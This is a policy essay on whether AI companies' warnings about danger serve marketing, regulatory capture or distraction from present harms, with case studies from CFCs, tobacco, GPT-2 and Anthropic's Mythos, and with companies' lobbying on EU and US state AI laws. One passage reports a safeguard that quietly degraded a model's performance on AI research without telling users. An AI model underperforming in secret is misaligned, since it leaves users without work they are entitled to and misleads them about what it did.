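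The danger from CFCs was real, and regulating them worked. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production of the main CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports that countries have since phased out more than 99% of the chemicals covered, and expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by mid-century. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), but NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributed the extra loss to the weather. The atmospheric scientist Laura Revell said in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) that almost the entire layer would have gone by mid-century if emissions had continued at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s.

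DuPont's warning was therefore true and the basis of a good policy, even though the company stood to profit from it. A legislator who had rejected the treaty because DuPont wanted it would have made a serious mistake. But governments went further than DuPont wanted. The company preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while American regulators and environmental groups pushed for ten. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes that DuPont had hoped to sell. Electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Maxwell and Briscoe call this kind of alliance "the green and the greedy", and it worked here partly because the environmental groups had their own scientists and kept asking for more.

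### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

By the time Philip Morris asked for regulation, nobody could seriously dispute the danger of cigarettes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) put the toll at more than 400,000 American deaths a year. In the 1990s Philip Morris and other companies had sued to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes, and won in the Supreme Court in 2000. That year Philip Morris began lobbying for a new law that would give the agency narrower powers.

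Philip Morris's internal documents show that it sought government regulation because its bad reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale (McDaniel and Malone, 2005, *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*). Executives hoped regulation would make the company look responsible and help it in court. The company's market research suggested another benefit. It found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes could be safe, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005).

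Philip Morris also sold about half the cigarettes in the United States. The bill restricted advertising and required approval for most new products, which would make it harder for other brands to take customers from Marlboro. An R.J. Reynolds spokesman told Convenience Store News, in *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, that it was the "most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades". Some called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", according to Oneindia (2007). The bill banned every added flavour in cigarettes except menthol, which many people thought was exempted to win Philip Morris's support. This case is much closer to the entry-barrier version of the argument about AI than anything in the history of recombinant DNA.

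Congress passed the law in June 2009, and its results have been mixed. It let the FDA order changes to cigarettes, but not ban them or remove all their nicotine. *The actual and anticipated effects of a menthol cigarette ban* cites a finding that cigarette use among young people fell by 17% after the ban on other flavours, although some of them turned to cigars and other tobacco. The law also required large picture warnings, but cigarette companies sued and a court struck the warnings down in 2012. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* describes further lawsuits that delayed a second set. When the FDA proposed a deep cut in nicotine, the leading manufacturers argued that it would violate the law, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden’s Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut*. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in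 2009 to about 11% in 2023, but it had been falling since the 1960s, so the law can't be the only cause.

Health experts disagreed about whether to accept the bargain. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, welcomed several parts of the law but thought its supporters had settled for terms negotiated in a less favourable political climate. They cited an earlier bargain, the 1965 law that put health warnings on cigarette packets. Those warnings gave the companies a defence when sick smokers sued, and the law also stopped states from controlling cigarette advertising. The 2009 law was probably better than none. But Philip Morris, unlike DuPont, continued to sell the dangerous product, and it influenced the limits on the regulator's powers.

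The case also shows that admitting danger can help sales by improving a company's reputation. Critics of AI firms tend to overlook this, and usually say that warnings make a product seem powerful. Philip Morris wanted customers, jurors and politicians to think well of the company, and gained nothing from making cigarettes sound more lethal. A lawyer for its parent company said openly that supporting the bill would strengthen its reputation as the "most responsible" manufacturer. An AI company could gain in the same way from seeming careful, even if its warnings didn't make its products seem powerful.

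### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, helped develop it. The company at first published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

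Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear while making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work. Headlines that called the model too dangerous to release went further than OpenAI, which had described its decision to withhold it as an experiment. The delay also prevented little. That August, two graduate students released a similar model they trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

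GPT-2 wrote fluently but soon drifted off topic, so it was a poor tool for propagandists. OpenAI's warning was premature for that model but a fair forecast of later ones, which people have used for phishing and political propaganda. OpenAI had asked for time to study a risk it could not measure, much as Berg had, and it published the model after seeing little harm.

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI that July, five months after the announcement. OpenAI had nothing to sell until the following year. A critic might suspect that fear of GPT-2 had helped, but an email made public in a later antitrust case against Google suggests that Microsoft was worried about falling behind Google. In the email, from June 2019, Microsoft's Kevin Scott wrote that he had become "very, very worried" about how far his company was behind Google in training large models. Satya Nadella, the chief executive,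 forwarded it to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal. The court released the email with long passages blacked out, so the evidence is incomplete, but Scott was plainly concerned with what OpenAI could build and what Google already had.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to offer it to the public. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the industry needed time to prepare. Mythos had already found thousands of serious weaknesses, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could repair their software first. It also published a 244-page report on the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the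 first such report Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling to the public.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos was quickly accused of being marketing. In *Anthropic's Mythos*, Trent asked whether it was carefully crafted hype and said such claims were "like catnip" for the technology press. But Willison (2026), an independent developer, defended the programme on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security expert Alex Stamos agreed that the programme was "really necessary" and said he thought freely downloadable models would catch up at finding bugs in only about six months. Stamos works for a security company, and Platformer's writer disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic, so neither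 was wholly disinterested.

Outsiders could check this warning much more easily than the one about GPT-2, because they could test whether a weakness in a program existed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported finding 271 previously unknown weaknesses with Mythos and fixing them, according to Build Fast with AI. The evidence on misuse is less direct. Few people had access to the preview, so a lack of attacks using it would be little evidence of what criminals might have done. However, Anthropic had reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used an earlier Claude model against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The danger Anthropic described in April was real, and calling the announcement hype was a mistake, even if it was also good publicity.

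The claim that companies play up danger to increase sales is hard to test with Mythos, because the ability that makes the model dangerous also makes it worth buying. Both a bank and a thief would pay for a model that finds holes in the bank's software. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* put the price for partners at five times that of Anthropic's next most capable model. Customers may have paid it because the warning impressed them, or because the model was better and cost more to run. Anthropic, like DuPont, was also selling a remedy for the danger it described.

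Anthropic's valuation doesn't settle the question either. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, before Mythos was announced, and at $1.5 trillion in November. Its value doubled about every five months before the announcement and grew at roughly the same pace afterwards. Any effect the warning had is too small to detect from three valuations. A better test would be to show buyers the same evidence of a model's abilities with and without a warning, then ask what they would pay.

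Acting on a warning can also annoy customers. Anthropic later released Mythos 5 along with Fable 5, a public version with added safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, one safeguard made the model perform worse on research into building advanced AI, without the user's knowledge. Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and other developers were furious. Anthropic soon changed the safeguard so users would know when it applied. A company that cared only about publicity could have issued the warning without adding the restrictions.

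### The harms AI firms play down

AI firms are much less open about harms they could be sued for now. A firm that admits its current product hurt a particular person could lose a lawsuit, whereas nobody can claim damages because it warned that a future model might cause human extinction. Tobacco companies reasoned the same way about admitting that cigarettes are addictive.

On copyright, OpenAI and Anthropic have defended themselves as most companies would. In 2023 Anthropic told the US Copyright Office that it had trained Claude in a "quintessentially lawful" way. Authors sued, and in June 2025 a judge ruled that training a model on books could be legal but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. When the New York Times complained that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles almost word for word, OpenAI called this a rare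 bug.

Larger technology companies have responded to claims of harm in almost the same way the tobacco industry did. In a trial in early 2026 over whether Meta and YouTube had designed addictive products, experts for the two companies argued that the evidence of harm was too weak. Kayser-Bril, who describes the trial, contrasts this defence by "Big Tech" with the warnings of "Big AI". But Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, are also among the largest AI developers, and Google DeepMind's chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

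OpenAI has both disclosed and denied harm related to suicide. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the time, the company was being sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In November OpenAI argued in court that ChatGPT had not caused his death and that he had misused the product.

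## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

AI companies talk more freely about extinction than about copyright or suicide, over which they could lose money in court now. They therefore have a motive to change the subject, but they may not have succeeded. The complaint that they change the subject is older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, based on interviews from 2022, reports specialists' concern that stories about superintelligence could distract people from pressing issues. In a June 2023 editorial, Nature's editors wanted people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as quoted in a reply, *Big bang, low bar*.

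Warnings about extinction could distract the public, the press or legislators, and each possibility needs its own evidence. A person can worry about both extinction and deepfakes, but a legislative committee that uses its only free afternoon to discuss extinction has no time left for deepfakes.

### The public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Of the participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the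 same across subjects.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12, could be chance |
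| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in May. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. In February, the extinction headlines even made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. People who had just read about extinction still thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction.

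Hoes is not an obvious ally of the people who give these warnings. She called the warnings "sci-fi doom" when she announced her results, according to *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The article's title still overstates the findings. The experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read five headlines, and years of news might affect those opinions differently. Participants could also give every danger the highest rating, so the ratings can't show which one they would put first. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which force a choice, but their short article uses the ratings to test for distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, adds that the result does not show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. Hoes was more careful in an announcement from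 the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Newer surveys don't settle whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event on Soares's own book, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among attendees who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. The questions covered only existential risk, so the survey can't show whether these people became less concerned about discrimination or fraud.

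Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They say people become more concerned when they hear about harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction would be a poor way for a company to distract the public from those harms.

### The press

Distraction is more plausible in newspapers, because their space is limited. On 8 June 2023, nine days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, a blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a news database and found more than 2,000 articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". The count doesn't show whether those articles replaced others about present harms.

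In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared 5,846 articles published on 18 popular news sites in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. They used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as someone giving a warning. Media attention to AI rose tenfold and the coverage linked AI more closely with dangers and risks, so readers were seeing far more about AI's dangers in total. But the period ended on 31 May 2023, a day after the extinction statement, so the comparison can't show how the statement affected coverage.

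In a larger study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 12,385 articles about AI's harms from six countries, covering January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model to sort the harms into seven categories, and its labels closely matched their own on a sample of 300. In American outlets, 37.3% of the articles covered social, economic or environmental harm, and 31.1% covered misuse such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20.2%, and failures of AI systems in 20.0%.

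Extinction belongs to that last category, along with ordinary faults such as a chatbot that ignores its own rules, so it probably made up well below a fifth of the coverage. In this category, right-wing outlets tended to write about mass harm and loss of control, while left-wing ones wrote about unreliable products. But Allaham and colleagues combined almost three years of articles, so they can't say whether growing coverage of one subject reduced coverage of another. They also had to leave out paywalled articles.

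Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched the Wall Street Journal for articles that used terms for both AI and risk, and found that their share of the newspaper's output rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. A statistical program then grouped the articles by words that tended to appear together. The resulting topics matched privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social and economic harm. No topic matched discrimination or the safety of AI systems, which includes loss of control, well enough to form a separate category. Discrimination may have received too little coverage, but coverage of extinction had not replaced it. A business newspaper is an unusual sample, however, because its readers want to know about risks to companies.

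Coverage of present harms has also grown in the narrower field of language models in health. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), which examines public discussion of these models, shows that mentions of unreliable information and poor accountability increased over time.

Journalists may neglect present harms simply because they rely on companies for news about AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* summarises research showing that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that much of it is favourable. An editor who fills a page with a company's product announcement has less room to cover the people the product harms, whether or not anyone mentions extinction.

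A proper test would check, week by week, whether the same newspapers publish less about discrimination when they publish more about extinction. None of these studies does that, but they make it hard to believe that talk of extinction has come to dominate the news.

### The Senate hearings

A US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all 15 hours of testimony. She marked passages of up to six lines and grouped them into themes, looking for beliefs that industry witnesses and senators shared.

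Leach found that witnesses and senators shared three beliefs, none of them about extinction. They agreed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies developing it were advancing the country's values against China's. Senators sometimes dropped the qualifications that witnesses had included. Altman said his company hoped to build tools that could one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. At a later hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

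Leach argues that these beliefs drew attention away from harms such as automated scams and pollution from data centres. If so, promises distracted the senators more than warnings did, which fits the exemption version of the argument better than the distraction version. The hearings also covered present harms, with one on journalism and another on election deepfakes.

Her method may have missed some of the influence of warnings, because she was looking for visions of progress and for the industry's picture of the public interest, and she sorted the passages alone. Senators did hear about catastrophe from Amodei and Bengio, who testified at the same hearing in July 2023. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he still considered a pause unrealistic, so the warning did not persuade him to slow the companies down.

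### How stories about AI limit the choice of laws

Even if legislators discuss every kind of harm, the way people describe AI could make some laws seem pointless. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compared three texts to see how this might happen. One came from Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction. Another, by Andreessen, praised technological growth. The third came from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does to marginalised communities. The researchers compared the future each text described, who would gain or lose in that future, how the text presented science and how much control it attributed to people.

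They argue that all three groups make AI's course seem fixed, which narrows the debate. People who fear extinction favour central control, Andreessen's side rejects regulation, and some critics of present harms think reform is futile. This is a useful warning that subjects other than extinction can also draw attention away from practical policy.

The texts only partly support the argument. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that DAIR thinks communities can reshape or refuse AI and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to be able to halt it, so neither group treats the future as fixed. One text per group is also a small sample, and the researchers did not measure whether any official changed a policy after reading one.

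### Laws on present harms since 2023

In several areas, legislators passed more laws against present harms after the spring of 2023 than before. If talk of extinction had drawn attention away from those harms, they should have passed fewer.

California offers the best comparison because the same politicians dealt with laws on both catastrophic risks and present harms. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, but signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including several against sexual or political deepfakes. Federal courts later struck down two of the laws on political deepfakes. In September 2025 Newsom signed a different bill on catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed a bill requiring companion chatbot companies to have procedures for users who talk about suicide, but vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots the same day.

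Congress also acted on deepfakes. In May 2025 President Trump signed a law that made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images.

Privacy is a less clear case. A broad federal privacy bill failed in 2024, but a similar one had failed in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The number of states with broad privacy laws rose from five at the end of 2022 to about nineteen two years later.

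Rules against discrimination did worst. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on discrimination by AI systems, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had covered discrimination, fraud and privacy as well as safety tests for the largest models. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. The administration that cut back federal rules on discrimination was also dismissing warnings of catastrophe. If those warnings had been drawing attention away from discrimination, one would expect rules against it to gain support once the warnings were dismissed.

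No one can tell from these laws what would have happened without the warnings. Legislators might have passed even more, and ChatGPT itself gave people new reasons to worry about deepfakes and children. But anyone who claims that the warnings held such laws back needs an example of a bill that the warnings delayed.

### The EU AI Act

Kayser-Bril's example is the EU AI Act, which he says von der Leyen pushed to weaken after her September 2023 speech on extinction.

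In the months after her speech, however, some of the strongest pressure to weaken the act was on a part that catastrophe warnings supported. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of the most general AI models mostly regulate themselves. The negotiators rejected that idea in December and kept binding rules for these models, as well as the rules on hiring software and other systems that can discriminate.

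The clearest retreat came more than two years after the speech. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, and the delay became law in 2026. The duties for the most capable general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025. Officials delayed protection against a present harm while keeping rules aimed partly at a future one, as we would expect if the distraction version were right.

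The difference has other possible explanations. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed for the high-risk rules were not ready. Those rules also affect many more businesses, including banks and employers that use AI but don't build it, and companies lobbied for a delay. By then European leaders were worried about slow growth and about falling behind the United States and China. Any of these could have led to the postponement even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

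Kayser-Bril's case therefore rests on the order of two events, and much else happened between them. Internal documents could support it, for example by showing that officials moved staff from work on discrimination to work on catastrophic risks, or that they thought the act's original concerns had become less important.

### Whether the companies disappear from view

The strongest argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms concerns industry power. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites two prominent critics of the technology industry, Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, as arguing that talk of a superintelligent takeover diverts attention from the few companies that control the computers and the money. A legislator could spend years discussing AI's dangers without asking whether those companies are too powerful.

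In their review *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) provide some evidence that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none discussed the economic, material or political conditions under which companies would build an AI that posed such a risk. The papers usually described AI as something that develops by itself, without mentioning who would own it, supply its chips or regulate it. One exception compared uncontrolled AI to corporations that already manipulate people for profit.

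Bareis and colleagues argue that this matters because the public and politicians have limited attention, so focusing on one future leaves less for others, or for the present. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, conclude from 31 texts by technology commentators that talk of AI acting on its own hides the people who build it and makes democratic control seem less possible. Readers who see a machine as the source of the danger may forget that a company could decide not to build it.

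This is a serious criticism of the academic papers, but it is weaker evidence about politics. Bareis and colleagues chose papers that were mainly about existential risk, so unsurprisingly many covered little else. They also left out books, reports and blogs, which they acknowledge dominate the debate. And the absence of a topic from a journal article doesn't show that officials ignored it.

Some of the review's political examples count against its argument. It criticises SB 1047 for its alarming language about future models, but also reports that the bill would have made large technology companies test their models and accept legal liability. In that case, people worried about catastrophe wanted to hold companies responsible. The review also says that Andreessen and others close to Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen used his influence on that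 policy to oppose such warnings.

The usual reply is that concern about different harms can rise together. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, arguing that people should generally assume claims that one concern distracts from another are false. The concerns might support each other in practice, since a law that protects employees who report a dangerous model can also protect those who report a discriminatory one, and a regulator with skilled engineers can investigate both.

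Experts' priorities don't divide neatly into present harms and extinction risks either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who chose the three areas that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Many of these experts would presumably object to a policy that dealt only with extinction, or one that ignored it.

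A government can prioritise some harms over others when it divides up a budget or plans a meeting. Three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 were about misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control. The fourth covered risks to society, including elections and discrimination. The organisers said that international bodies and national governments were already dealing with those subjects.

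In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. The government kept the institute's work on the risks of chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and added a team to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It thus gave discrimination lower priority than other present harms, as well as future ones.

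## What have AI companies asked lawmakers for?

Executives can praise regulation in a speech without committing to anything, but when a legislature publishes a bill with duties, deadlines and fines, companies write letters about the parts they want changed. Those letters, along with consultation responses and leaked documents, are a good way to test two versions of the critics' argument. If the entry-barrier version is right, the largest firms should ask for costly rules without exemptions for small developers. If the exemption version is right, they should ask for lighter rules and cite growth or competition with China.

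### Altman's licensing proposal

In May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, it would license AI projects above "a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. His other suggestions were more tentative. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he mentioned "licensing or registration requirements" and testing models before release. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman called it "essential" to develop regulations that encourage safety and leave people access to the technology's benefits.

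The senators responded warmly. Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". The law firm Pillsbury named three Democrats and a Republican who supported a new agency. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run it. Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend people. The authority version predicts this kind of deference.

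AI companies disagreed about how they should be regulated, BigDATAwire (2023) reported. Microsoft endorsed licences in the same month as the hearing. Google told the Commerce Department it would rather rely on existing agencies, and IBM's witness at the hearing also opposed creating a new one.

Altman's licensing proposal is the best evidence for the view that AI companies sought regulation to keep competitors out. OpenAI could have obtained a licence more easily than a newcomer training its first large model, and an open-source developer might not have obtained one at all. But Altman never supplied a bill or a figure for the threshold above which a model would need a licence, so nobody can work out whom the rule would have excluded. That same month, he also wrote that regulators should exempt models below the threshold because open-source projects and small start-ups were important. A firm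 trying to shut out start-ups would have resisted that exemption, though the exemption would not have helped a rich newcomer training a model above the threshold.

OpenAI soon lost interest in licences. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a licensing plan in September 2023, but it never became law. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) noted the contrast with his earlier appearance. He also told Senator Ted Cruz that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Republicans hostile to regulation controlled Congress by then, so he may have been adapting to his audience in 2025, or on both occasions.

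### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

Eight months before the 2023 hearing, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page white paper arguing that general-purpose models like GPT-3 should not be classified as "high-risk" under the AI Act. Legislators were considering that classification, which carries the act's strictest requirements. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed the lobbying a month after Altman's testimony.

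Google and Microsoft had taken the same position, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). They wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply a model to a risky task, which are often smaller than the companies that build it. This fits the exemption version, since both firms wanted fewer duties for themselves. Their position would also have left smaller firms with the strictest duties, although those firms were customers, not rivals.

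The request had some merit. Using a model to write birthday poems isn't dangerous in the way that using one for hiring is, and an employer knows how it uses the model. But the employer can't inspect the training data, so it may be unable to find or fix a bias that came from it.

OpenAI said that officials had asked for its views and that the draft AI Act had since changed substantially, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*. A Commission source said OpenAI had worried about "overregulation" but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like", according to the International Business Times. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat within days.

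Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* judged the lobbying a success, because the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. It set more limited duties for "foundation models", a category that OpenAI had encouraged. Google and Microsoft wanted much the same thing, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI contributed. OpenAI still faced regulation. Under the final act of 2024, developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, which only a few models did at the time, must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents.

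Many other firms lobbied on the act. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that two-thirds of European legislators' meetings about AI in 2023 were with industry. Meta gave policymakers 134 pages of suggested changes. Mistral, then a small start-up close to President Macron, wanted lighter rules as much as the large firms did, and almost caused the act to fail. Meta's Nick Clegg argued for attention to current problems over "speculative future risks". Transformer suspected him of trying to divide the people who wanted regulation. If so, a large firm was using present harms to draw attention away from future ones, the reverse of the claim that companies use future risks to distract from present harms.

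### California's SB 1047

California nearly passed a much stricter AI law than any other American state had. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. A company that adapted someone else's model would have been covered only if it spent more than $10 million doing so. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut their models down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

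The thresholds exempted nearly every small developer, but most of the largest firms still opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that the bill would threaten California's growth and that Congress should handle such matters. Google and Meta also objected. The AI Now Institute pointed out that in just fifteen months Altman had gone from calling regulation essential to lobbying against "a minor safety provision". Elon Musk supported the bill, although it could have covered his company, xAI.

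Anthropic at first would not support the bill without amendments. It objected mainly that the state could punish a company for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Legislators limited that power and dropped a proposed new regulator. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain. The AI Now Institute calls this waffling. Amodei's statement may have been an honest estimate, but the amendments also reduced Anthropic's legal exposure.

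Andreessen Horowitz and many start-ups opposed the bill even though it exempted most small companies. Many start-ups build on open-source models that larger companies give away, and opponents reasonably worried that Meta might stop releasing its models if it could be liable for what other people did with them. The bill could therefore have helped OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Meta, because they kept their best models on their own servers. Andrew Ng feared that licences would have a similar effect. But OpenAI fought the bill, and Anthropic supported it only after weakening it.

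Opponents of the bill relied heavily on promises. Eight Democratic members of Congress told Newsom they were "very concerned" about its effect on California's "innovation economy". He vetoed it that September, and the AI Now Institute blames the pressure from opponents. The timing supports that explanation, but Newsom's main stated objection was to the threshold that protected small developers. He said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

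### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for Google, and the law doesn't require outside audits.

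Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company already published most of the documents the law requires, so the law required little new work from it and stopped its rivals from publishing less. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that follow federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules. Meta called the law a positive step. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google helps fund, opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz said it risked squeezing out start-ups, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the law's revenue threshold of $500 million.

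New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was tougher when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train the most advanced models. It barred them from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the bill was too broad and said that large fines for technical mistakes could endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the bill and later became a target of AI companies' election spending, replied that small companies were exempt. The $100 million threshold did exclude them.

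The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and the open-source company Hugging Face, called the bill unworkable. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said it would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. They adopted the $500 million revenue threshold, cut the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a state office to oversee the law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result but also asked for a national law.

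Other states have since gone further or tried to. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported a dispute over a Massachusetts senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks.

### The attempts to preempt state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of those laws, including those on the largest models and on hiring software. Lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep it, and Andreessen Horowitz also supported it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the New York Times as "too blunt" and proposed a national transparency law. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove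 the moratorium.

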